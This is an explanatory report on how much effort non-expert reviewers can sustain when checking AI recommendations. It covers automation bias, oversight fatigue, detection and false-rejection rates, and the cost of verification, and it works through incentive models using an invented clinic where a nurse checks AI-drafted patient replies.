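# Checking AI recommendations: how much effort non-expert reviewers can sustain, and how to design the work

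## What checking an AI recommendation involves

AI systems draft letters, suggest diagnoses, summarise case files and rank job applicants, and many workplaces ask a person to check the result before anyone acts on it. That person is often a non-expert reviewer, such as a nurse, lawyer, caseworker or clerk with no training in how AI systems work. The reviewer's main task is verification, which means testing an AI output against evidence outside that output, such as a patient's record or a statute. Some laws require a reviewer, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. The practical reason for having one is that AI systems make mistakes, which tend to read as smoothly as the rest of the output.

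*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. These answers don't measure how good the checks are. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), university students strongly endorsed verifying AI output but reported less growth in their ability to judge its accuracy.

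This example uses an invented clinic and round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Patients send in questions, an AI system drafts the replies, and one nurse handles 100 drafts a day. Writing a reply by hand takes 6 minutes. Skimming a draft, which means reading it only for plausibility, takes 2. A full check, which compares the draft's claims with the patient's record and the clinic's guidance, takes 5. Thirty of the 100 drafts need an edit, and each edit takes 4 minutes. Five of those thirty contain an error that could harm a patient, and nothing on the screen shows which five.

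### An old problem in automation

Engineers met the nurse's difficulty decades before generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) looked at process plants, where operators monitored automatic controllers. She described a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also monitor the controller, which was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the controller decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, nobody can follow its decisions as they happen, and the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and added, citing research on vigilance, that nobody can watch a nearly unchanging display attentively for more than about half an hour.

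How far Bainbridge's argument applies depends on why the AI is used. The clinic's nurse could have written every reply unaided and can open the record with a click, so she can check the AI's work, and the issue is how much effort that takes. A hospital that buys software because it finds bleeds on brain scans that the staff miss is much closer to Bainbridge's plant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends her irony to AI agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, arguing that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases where oversight matters most.

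In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), the cognitive engineer David Woods described a computer consultant that asks for data, offers a solution and leaves the user to accept or override it. The user is formally in charge, but in practice the machine controls the exchange, while the user supplies the data, filters out poor answers and remains responsible for the outcome. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. He expected people to escape it either by always rejecting the machine's output, finding reasons as they went, or by giving up the decision entirely because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. A human specialist who is referred a case generally takes on both the authority and the responsibility.

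In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, applies Woods's point to generative AI. She compares checking AI output to supervising a very fast, polished intern who presents good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears none of the consequences.

### The steps of a check

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. For a single output, it helps to break the work into smaller steps. The reviewer notices that something may be wrong, finds evidence, compares the output with it, decides what to do, corrects the output, and checks the corrected version.

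Suppose a patient of the invented clinic asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The AI drafts a friendly reply saying yes, with food, for a few days. But the patient's record lists warfarin, a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Nothing in the draft's wording seems odd, so a nurse who skims it will catch the error only if the question happens to bring other medicines to mind. In a full check, the nurse always opens the medication list, but must still recognise why warfarin matters. Gaube and colleagues distinguish having the right information, spotting the relevant cue in it and interpreting that cue correctly. A check can fail at either of the last two steps even with the record open.

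Once the nurse has seen the conflict, they can edit the draft, discard it or pass the question to a doctor. Finding a mistake lengthens the job, because a correction can also be wrong and needs checking too. For example, paracetamol is a common substitute for ibuprofen, but a patient with liver disease may need a lower dose. Feigh notes in the Kansas Press Association article that people are less likely to fix a mistake they have found when the fix takes more work. She also observes that a writer generally knows when a text is done, but a checker has no obvious point at which to stop because they don't know whether an error exists or what form it might take.

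In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks the researchers had supplied. The table shows how many of those 71 tasks remained after each step of checking.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
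|---|---|
| Participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 of 71. The most common failure was to check something other than what mattered. In a billing task, for instance, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing cancelled charges would necessarily have shown this. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. The exact proportions apply only to these short programming exercises with planted defects, where success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. But the nurse can make the same mistake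 by carefully confirming the patient's name and appointment date without ever opening the medication list.

Some checks also provide better evidence than others. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists cross-referencing outside sources, consulting experts and checking cited references as forms of verification. One student in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* redid calculations by hand and another went back to the original sources, but a third treated agreement between different AI answers as a check. Such agreement is weak evidence because two systems can share an error. Asking the same system to check its own work provides even weaker evidence if the reviewer doesn't know what it tested.

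### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An output is correct or wrong, and the reviewer accepts it or does not.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Output correct | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Output wrong | Overreliance | Detection |

Two rates follow, each with its own denominator:

- Detection rate = wrong outputs the reviewer catches ÷ all wrong outputs
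- False rejection rate = correct outputs the reviewer rejects or needlessly changes ÷ all correct outputs

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, so its rate is one minus the rate at which reviewers detect wrong outputs. The term describes behaviour, not attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that reliance does not always follow trust, since a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

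Say the nurse catches three of the five dangerous drafts and rewrites seven of the 70 that need no edit. The detection rate is 60%, the overreliance rate 40% and the false rejection rate 10%. The other 25 drafts need a harmless edit, such as adding a missing phone number, and don't count toward any of these rates. A nurse who sent all 100 drafts unread would send 95 safe replies but have a detection rate of zero.

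Scores that merge the two rates can mislead in this way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants responded appropriately, by following good advice or overriding bad advice, in 61.8% of trials with the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%. When the researchers plotted the two behaviours separately, they found that the richer displays had not made participants better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

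A reviewer can also raise the detection rate simply by rejecting more. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore borrow signal detection theory, as Woods had done in a footnote in 1985. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person tells wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. In its standard form,

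d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where d′ is sensitivity and z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For the nurse above, d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. Imagine a colleague who catches four of the five dangerous drafts but needlessly rewrites 17 of the 70 good ones: d′ = 0.84 − (−0.70) = 1.54. The colleague is no better at telling good drafts from bad. Acting on weaker evidence, the colleague stops one more dangerous reply at the price of ten needless rewrites. The clinic may well want that trade, though a real estimate would need far more than five errors.

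### Two kinds of non-expert

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either domain experts, who have the background to judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The clinic's nurse, who knows medicine but not AI, is a domain expert. A receptionist working through the same queue would have neither kind of expertise. This difference is easy to miss because an AI engineer would consider both of them non-experts.

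In 1985 Woods asked how much expertise a person needs to recognise a wrong output, and he suggested cues that draw on different kinds of knowledge. A reviewer may sense that an answer looks strange for this type of problem, which takes some grasp of the subject, or may recall that the machine usually fails in this situation, which takes experience with the machine. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, while experience with AI agents showed no association with success. The groups at either end had only six and seven people, and people who have used AI agents a lot may not have learned how they fail. Still, the result suggests that knowing the subject helps a reviewer more than having used AI a lot.

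Much of the experimental research has studied people more like the receptionist. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and two used people with domain or AI experience. Whether someone is a lay reviewer also depends on the question. The same nurse becomes one when a patient asks about insurance.

### Four causes of poor checking

If the nurse sends the ibuprofen reply unchanged, "overreliance" describes what happened but not why. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats automation bias, decision fatigue and disengagement as separate ways human scrutiny becomes superficial, and there is good reason to distinguish such causes.

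Oversight fatigue is a decline in how carefully a reviewer checks, caused by the number or duration of the checks. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that "alert fatigue" had no clear definition in medicine. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City to test two versions of it, overload and desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. However, clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over the following months. What people had been calling fatigue was therefore associated more with the number of reminders in a visit than with the amount of work. The study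 compared averages between clinicians, so it does not show whether individual clinicians tired late in the day.

After dozens of sound drafts, approval becomes a habit, even for reviewers who aren't tired. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described examining a system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it was doing well. Bainbridge had noticed that requiring operators to keep a log does not prevent this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Habits can also help, such as always opening the medication list before reading the draft.

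Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available evidence. The formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, covers omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction. The bias is easiest to see when people using a machine are compared with people working unaided. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without software. Tiredness alone does not explain that difference, but a wish to save effort might. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found that complacency about automation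 arises when manual tasks compete with it for the operator's attention.

Finally, the nurse may have decided that the check was not worth five minutes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that overreliance is a strategic choice, in which people weigh the time and effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Skipping the check is sensible for a reply about opening hours. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to knowing full well when they were relying too much on AI, and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Another said that when really busy they might not even realise they were doing it. The 2022 paper describes the weighing as subconscious, so choice and habit are harder to separate than those words suggest.

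Different causes of poor checking should need different remedies. A break should help a tired reviewer but not change a habit, while making checks easier should help when a reviewer is trying to save effort. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth draws a related contrast between being burdened by too much to verify and losing vigilance because there is too little to do. He thinks these problems call for almost opposite responses, and that both can affect the same person on the same day. At worst, people become too exhausted to catch errors and then stop caring whether they catch them.

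## Counting the cost of a check

The invented clinic's two minutes for a skim and five for a full check are round numbers. A real clinic should measure its own verification cost before it buys the drafting system, because that cost can determine whether the system saves any time. Verification cost is the time, mental effort and interaction steps that a check takes.

### Where the minutes go

Most of the three extra minutes of a full check go to finding and comparing evidence. For the ibuprofen reply, the nurse may need the clinic's guidance on painkillers as well as the patient's medication list. If these and the draft are in separate windows, she has to remember the drug names while she switches and find her place again when she returns. She also has to decide when she has looked at enough. If she has found an error, she then spends four minutes on the edit, which should include rechecking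 the corrected reply.

The length of a draft is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which deals with scientific research, argues that the time depends on how novel the material is, what evidence is available, what the reviewer knows and the consequences of relying on the output. A two-line reply about warfarin can take longer to check than a full page on preparing for a blood test. Checks that average five minutes may therefore vary widely, and a clinic that times only its easy messages will set the nurse's workload too high.

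This time is hard to budget because checking has no clear end point, a problem Karen Feigh describes in the Kansas Press Association article. A nurse who has checked a draft reply for three minutes and found no errors doesn't know whether the draft is sound or she looked in the wrong place. Feigh adds that checking can also be hard on motivation, because writing produces visible progress while a check may show only that nothing was wrong. That can feel unproductive when the system is usually right.

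She also draws on older research. A meta-analysis of 86 studies found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read, and other work found that easy-to-read text seems more believable. These findings fit clinical work, although the studies weren't about reviewing AI output. Someone writing advice on painkillers has to think about the patient's other medicines, but can read a fluent draft without doing so. Feigh calls the change from writing to checking a "skill swap" and thinks employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted output must give them the time, training and authority to verify it.

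Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses search theory, the mathematics of looking for something that may not be there, to calculate when a checker should stop. Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error, and finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each extra minute adds less than the one before. If a found error takes R minutes to repair and a missed one costs c minutes later, the best checking time is

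V = κ × ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − R).

Checking isn't worth the effort when the error rate is below q₀. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes for κ, 10 for R and 600 for c, so q₀ is about 0.85%. At the clinic, where 5% of drafts are dangerous, the same values would require checks of about nine minutes, which is longer than it takes to write the reply by hand.

The formula assumes that the reviewer keeps looking in places where the error could turn up. A nurse who rereads the ibuprofen draft for nine minutes without opening the record still won't find out about the warfarin. She also doesn't know the error rate, or how to express the harm of a bleed in minutes. It is more practical for her to stop once she has checked a short list, such as medicines, allergies and dose, although the list won't help her catch errors that nobody thought to include.

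### From minutes per check to time saved

Once a clinic has its own figures, the basic calculation is simple:

time saved per item = time by hand − (review time + share needing edits × edit time)

| Minutes per reply | Skim | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Review time | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Editing (0.3 × 4) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Time saved | 2.8 | −0.2 |

Over 100 replies, the nurse who skims saves 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the nurse who checks fully loses 20 minutes. Both nurses use the same software and drafts, so a claim that the system "saves time" means little without a description of the check. The break-even review time is 4.8 minutes per reply.

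A shorter check would help the careful nurse more than better drafts would. If only 10% of drafts needed an edit, she would save 0.6 minutes per reply with a full check, and even perfect drafts would save her only one minute if she still had to check them all. Cutting the full check from five minutes to three would save 1.8 minutes per reply with the current drafts.

The formula also makes skimming look better than it is. It counts editing time for every draft that needs an edit, but a nurse spends time only on the edits she makes. If she skims and misses four of the five dangerous drafts, she makes 26 edits instead of 30, and the measured saving rises from 2.8 to 2.96 minutes, so missing errors makes her look more efficient. Needless rewrites lower the measured saving, and seven of them a day would add 28 minutes.

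*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, applied a harsher version of this formula to 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred its output to the human version 39% of the time. Including the time to review the output and redo the other 61% from scratch reduced the speedup from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. By the same calculation, using the older GPT-4o took longer than doing the tasks by hand.

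Both main inputs have weaknesses. The 109 minutes came from monitoring software, but it recorded people grading work, not preparing to send it to a client. Experts reported the 404 minutes themselves, and other professionals then validated the figures. The assumption that every losing draft needs a complete redo is also pessimistic, since many were acceptable. Lijo recalculated the speedup as if drafts took no time to fix and got 3.56. Even with an instant and flawless model, the speedup could not exceed about 3.7 while a person still spends 109 minutes on review, so progress in AI since GPT-5 does not raise that limit. The clinic's limits are 3 for a skim and 1.2 for a full check.

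None of these speedups accounts for the errors that get through. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI draft for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six, but in effect leaves 28 minutes of work to whoever finds the errors. Lijo measures this tradeoff by dividing the minutes saved by the number of extra errors let through. At the clinic, skimming takes 300 fewer minutes a day than full checking. If it lets through three more dangerous replies, it saves time overall only if each takes less than 100 minutes to put right, and a serious bleed takes far longer than that.

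The same calculation can be applied to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. By Lijo's figures, the AI was worth using on that task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

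### What the instruments miss

Timing people as they work is the obvious method, and it is much more reliable than asking them afterwards. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 real tasks done by 16 software developers. The developers estimated at the end that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, but the times they had recorded for each task showed that it had lengthened them by 19%.

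That slowdown no longer describes current tools. In a February follow-up, METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, estimated that returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. It suspected that the true gain was larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. The warning about memory still applies. In a separate survey (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median speedup of three times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

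A stopwatch measures the total time a check takes, but not how much of it goes to reading, searching and correcting. Interaction logs, which record events such as opening a draft or clicking "accept", seem to provide that breakdown. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested how well they do so. Twenty-one programmers worked with the coding assistant Copilot, then watched recordings of their screens and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the session, more than any other activity.

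The log alone would have missed much of this checking. When programmers accepted a suggestion and meant to check it later, they took an average of 3.25 seconds to accept it. Including the checking they did afterwards raised the average to 15.21 seconds. Copilot has changed a great deal since 2022, but time to acceptance still leaves out any later checking. A clinic's log could also overstate checking time, for example by counting ten minutes when a draft stayed open while the nurse took a phone call.

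Edit distance counts how many characters or words differ between the draft and the final text. It is easy to calculate, but it measures only typing. If the nurse changes "is safe" to "is not safe", she prevents serious harm but scores lower than if she had written a friendlier greeting. A sound draft that she leaves unchanged scores zero whether she checked it for five minutes or never read it. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes how time spent verifying can cancel out the keystrokes that AI saves, and edit distance does not include that time.

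Mental effort should be measured separately from time, because one check can be more tiring than another that takes just as long. Researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. In the version that *GazeAgent* (2026) reproduces, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. The clinic could use it to compare two screen layouts. But the ratings depend on what people noticed about their own work, so a nurse who skimmed the ibuprofen reply and missed the danger may honestly report low effort and high success.

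Eye tracking records where people look and for how long, without relying on self-report, and researchers treat a widening pupil as a sign of effort. Its results don't always match self-reports. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an experiment with readers of AI-assisted news, NASA-TLX scores differed between political and lifestyle articles, but pupil size barely did. Eye tracking can show that the nurse looked at the word "warfarin", but not that she understood why it mattered.

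A reasonable pilot for the clinic would randomly assign a few hundred past questions to be answered by hand, with AI and a skim, or with AI and a full check. Nurses would record their time, and a doctor who didn't know which method produced which reply would look for errors in all of them. Lijo recommends this kind of blind audit for the unaided work too, because people also make mistakes without AI. He also advises comparing total hours. In the data from Becker and colleagues, AI added 19% to the time for the typical task but 24% to the total hours, which is the figure a manager needs to plan shifts.

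Patwardhan and colleagues note that reviewers get faster as they become familiar with a task, so a pilot that stops too early can mislead. Reviewers may also get careless. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated materials in a university course, advises teams to keep logging the checking time and changes for each item so they notice a decline in checking before it affects students.

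### What office workers report

Researchers have timed medical staff working on AI-drafted notes and messages, but most time figures for other office work come from people's memories. In the best-known academic survey, published at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2025, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. As *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) summarises it, respondents described their critical thinking as shifting from producing material to verifying information, integrating AI responses and overseeing tasks. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. The survey supports Feigh's idea of a skill swap, but it didn't measure time, so employers can't use it to decide how many hours to set aside for checking.

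Software companies do offer hours. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects several of their surveys:

- Foxit, which sells document software, found that executives believed AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking its output. Other users reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours 50 minutes on checks, a net loss of 14 minutes.
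- Workday estimated that correcting and rewriting poor output used up 37% of the time AI saved.
- Sage, which sells accounting software, reported that 48% of finance professionals spent at least 15 hours a week on verification.

These companies have products to sell, and Sage's report concludes that finance departments need AI that can explain its reasoning. Respondents also had to estimate, from memory, both the time they spent checking and the time the work would have taken without AI. Given the 40-point error in the developers' trial, a net loss of 14 minutes a week is indistinguishable from zero. Sage's 15 hours may include checks that accountants were already making before they used AI. The surveys make it plausible that checking uses up a substantial part of the savings, but a clinic shouldn't use their numbers to plan staffing. The same caution applies to surveys of strain. One survey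 of about 1,500 workers, described in McGraw Hill's *Is AI Productivity Prompting Burnout?* (2026), linked juggling AI tools to "brain fry".

### Costs that fall on someone else

The calculation so far covers only the person doing the check, but unchecked work also affects the people who receive it. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) used "workslop" for AI-generated material that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. They surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. According to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026), 41% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Among recipients, 42% came to see the sender as less trustworthy.

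The researchers used respondents' salaries and time estimates to put the cost at $186 per worker per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. Those figures match only if the $186 applies to the 41% who received workslop, which makes the average over all employees about $76. The two-hour estimate also comes from incidents that people remembered because they were a nuisance, so it is a poor guide to the average AI-assisted document. Stanford's Social Media Lab ran the survey jointly with BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching. In a follow-up, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) blame poor management and recommend building trust and a sense of control. The first two work for BetterUp, and the recommendations are close to what the company sells.

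Still, the senders partly confirm this account. In the same survey, 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low in effort or low in quality. In *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report from their global research that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it.

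Skipping a check can multiply the work as well as pass it to others. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that every reader who wants to verify a scientific text has to repeat the work. If 20 colleagues each spend five minutes checking a memo that its author could have checked once, the organisation spends 100 minutes instead of five. *Verified, not generated* similarly concludes that a named tutor should check AI-generated teaching material before release, especially in large courses, where the cost per student is lowest. It adds that universities should count this work in tutors' paid hours, or the saving will become unpaid labour.

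*AI Debt* (2026) therefore argues for measuring time across the whole workflow, including the time of the judges, teachers, managers and clients who deal with unverified output. The clinic would then also count the time spent on a reply after the nurse sends it. Suppose ten of the 100 patients phone because a skimmed reply left something out, and each call takes the receptionist ten minutes. Those calls use up 100 of the 280 minutes the clinic seemed to save, but they don't appear on the nurse's timesheet.

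## When reviewers skip the check

A full check costs the clinic's nurse three minutes more than a skim, and for most drafts those minutes turn up nothing. One way to explain whether she spends them is to treat checking as a choice. A reviewer who weighs only her own costs and benefits will check when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the draft contains a serious error, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss the reviewer bears if it slips through, and c the cost of the check. The left side is the trouble that a check saves her on average. Nobody does this multiplication at a screen, but the inequality predicts when people will check less: when errors are rare, when checks often miss them, when a miss has mild consequences for the reviewer, and when checking is hard work.

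### The nurse's threshold and the clinic's

The nurse reads every draft at least once, so c and d should measure only what a full check adds to a skim. Suppose a skim catches one in five dangerous drafts and a full check catches four in five. Then d is 0.6, and c is the extra three minutes a full check takes. Suppose also that a dangerous reply takes up 120 minutes of the nurse's time in phone calls, an incident report and a meeting with her manager. Checking saves her time on average only if more than 3 ÷ (0.6 × 120), or about 4.2%, of drafts are dangerous. The actual figure is 5%, so she has only a slight reason to check.

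The same reply takes up far more of the clinic's time, say 2,000 staff minutes for treatment, an investigation and a complaint. The clinic therefore benefits from full checks when more than 0.25% of drafts are dangerous. Between 0.25% and 4.2%, full checks benefit the clinic, but the nurse is better off skipping them.

| Dangerous drafts per 100 | Minutes a full check saves the nurse | Minutes it saves the clinic | Nurse's choice (cost: 3 minutes) | Dangerous replies sent per 100 |
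|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 60 | Full check | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 48 | Skim | 3.2 |
| 1.25 | 0.9 | 15 | Skim | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | Skim | 0.2 |

If a software update cuts the dangerous drafts from five per 100 to four, the nurse starts skimming and the number of dangerous replies that reach patients more than triples. The AI would have to cut dangerous drafts to 1.25 per 100 for patients to be as safe as they were before the update.

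Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a general version of this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker decides how much work to hand to an AI and how hard to verify the results, while the institution has its own gains and losses from the outcome. Their version of L also allows for the time corrections take and the chance that they are wrong. If the nurse's corrections take four minutes and are right 95% of the time, her effective L falls from 120 minutes to 110 and her threshold rises to about 4.5%.

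Huang and colleagues also show that small differences in ability can produce large differences in behaviour. In the clinic, for example, where a full check takes a fixed five minutes and 5% of drafts are dangerous, checking is worthwhile only if it adds more than 50 percentage points to the detection rate. A nurse for whom it adds 51 points should check every draft, and a colleague for whom it adds 49 should check none. An audit would make the first look conscientious and the second careless, although they are almost equally skilled and neither has misjudged anything. Real reviewers won't switch so sharply between checking everything and checking nothing, because their cases vary in risk and they don't know these numbers.

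L can also be measured in terms other than working time. A nurse who would lie awake worrying about a patient's bleed has an L much larger than 120 minutes, and a nurse who never hears what happened to the patient may have one below 120 minutes.

### Experiments on effort and pay

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea that people choose whether to check an AI's answer. Across five studies, 731 online participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI suggested one of four possible exits and was right 80% of the time. Participants got feedback during practice but not during the test, so they could not learn from their mistakes as they went.

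The researchers varied the effort required by using mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. When participants saw only a suggested exit, they accepted wrong suggestions more often in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. A wrong route always ran through a wall, so they could check it by following the line. Highlighting the route made no detectable difference in the small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, where finding the exit unaided took the most work. The researchers had predicted an effect in the medium mazes too, and the lack of a detectable one suggests that a modest saving in effort may not be enough to change what people do.

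The form of the route also mattered. Participants given written directions such as "left, up, right" had the same information but had to trace the path themselves, and they did no better than people who saw only the suggestion. In another version, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

In the study of pay, 114 people solved the largest mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Making the check easier by highlighting the route reduced overreliance more than the higher bonus did (by 2.47 versus 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical models). A final study measured how much pay 76 people would give up for help with a maze. They gave up about 19 more credits out of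 100 (roughly 2 cents) for highlighted routes than for written ones.

These results support the direction of each effect in the inequality, but the effects won't be the same size in a clinic. In the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the stakes were low, some participants enjoyed the mazes, and the explanations always showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong, which real systems' explanations don't do. A maze also contains all the evidence needed to check a route, whereas the nurse has to look for evidence in the patient's record.

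### Harder checks and automation bias

A review of older automation research, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), found a similar link between difficult checks and uncritical acceptance. Lyell and Coiera searched for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which automation led people into errors, although those people could have verified its output and done the task by hand. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, and only six were from health care. The reviewers rated each task's verification complexity, which is roughly how much a person has to take in and combine to check the machine's answer.

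Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people doing a single task, whereas the prevailing view among researchers who study people and machines was that it occurs only when people do several at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis and were complex to verify, so giving the nurse a quiet room might not be enough to make her check difficult drafts.

In terms of the inequality, a complex check can take longer and also find fewer errors. Suppose a draft recommends a dose that depends on the patient's kidney function, weight and other medicines. If a full check takes six extra minutes and adds only 40 percentage points to the detection rate, the nurse's threshold rises from 4.2% to 12.5%, so she has the least reason to check some of the drafts that are easiest to get wrong.

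The evidence that automation bias increases with verification complexity is weaker than later summaries suggest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) states the link as a fact. But Lyell and Coiera wrote only that automation bias "appears to be associated" with the mental load of a decision, and few of the 40 studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with a control condition, found that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias errors, contrary to the researchers' expectations. This may be because a complicated prescription can still be simple to check if the answer is one click away.

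### Why better AI can make careful review more expensive

If the nurse bears too little of the loss, the clinic could pay her for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that this gets more expensive as AI gets better, and called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, present it in a more general form. Applied to the clinic, the argument runs as follows:

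1. The clinic can't see how carefully the nurse checks, so it pays a bonus, R, for each reply that turns out to be correct.
2. A nurse who only skims still earns the bonus on most replies, because the AI is usually right.
3. A full check raises her chance of earning it by p × d, so it adds R × p × d to her expected pay.
4. She will therefore check only if R is greater than c ÷ (p × d).
5. As p falls, the necessary bonus rises, and the clinic has to pay it on almost every reply, including all those that the AI got right without her.

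If the nurse had no other reason to care, the bonus for each correct reply would have to be worth 100 minutes of her pay when 5% of drafts are dangerous, 500 minutes at 1%, and 5,000 minutes at 0.1%. No clinic would pay even 100 minutes' wages for a task that takes six minutes by hand.

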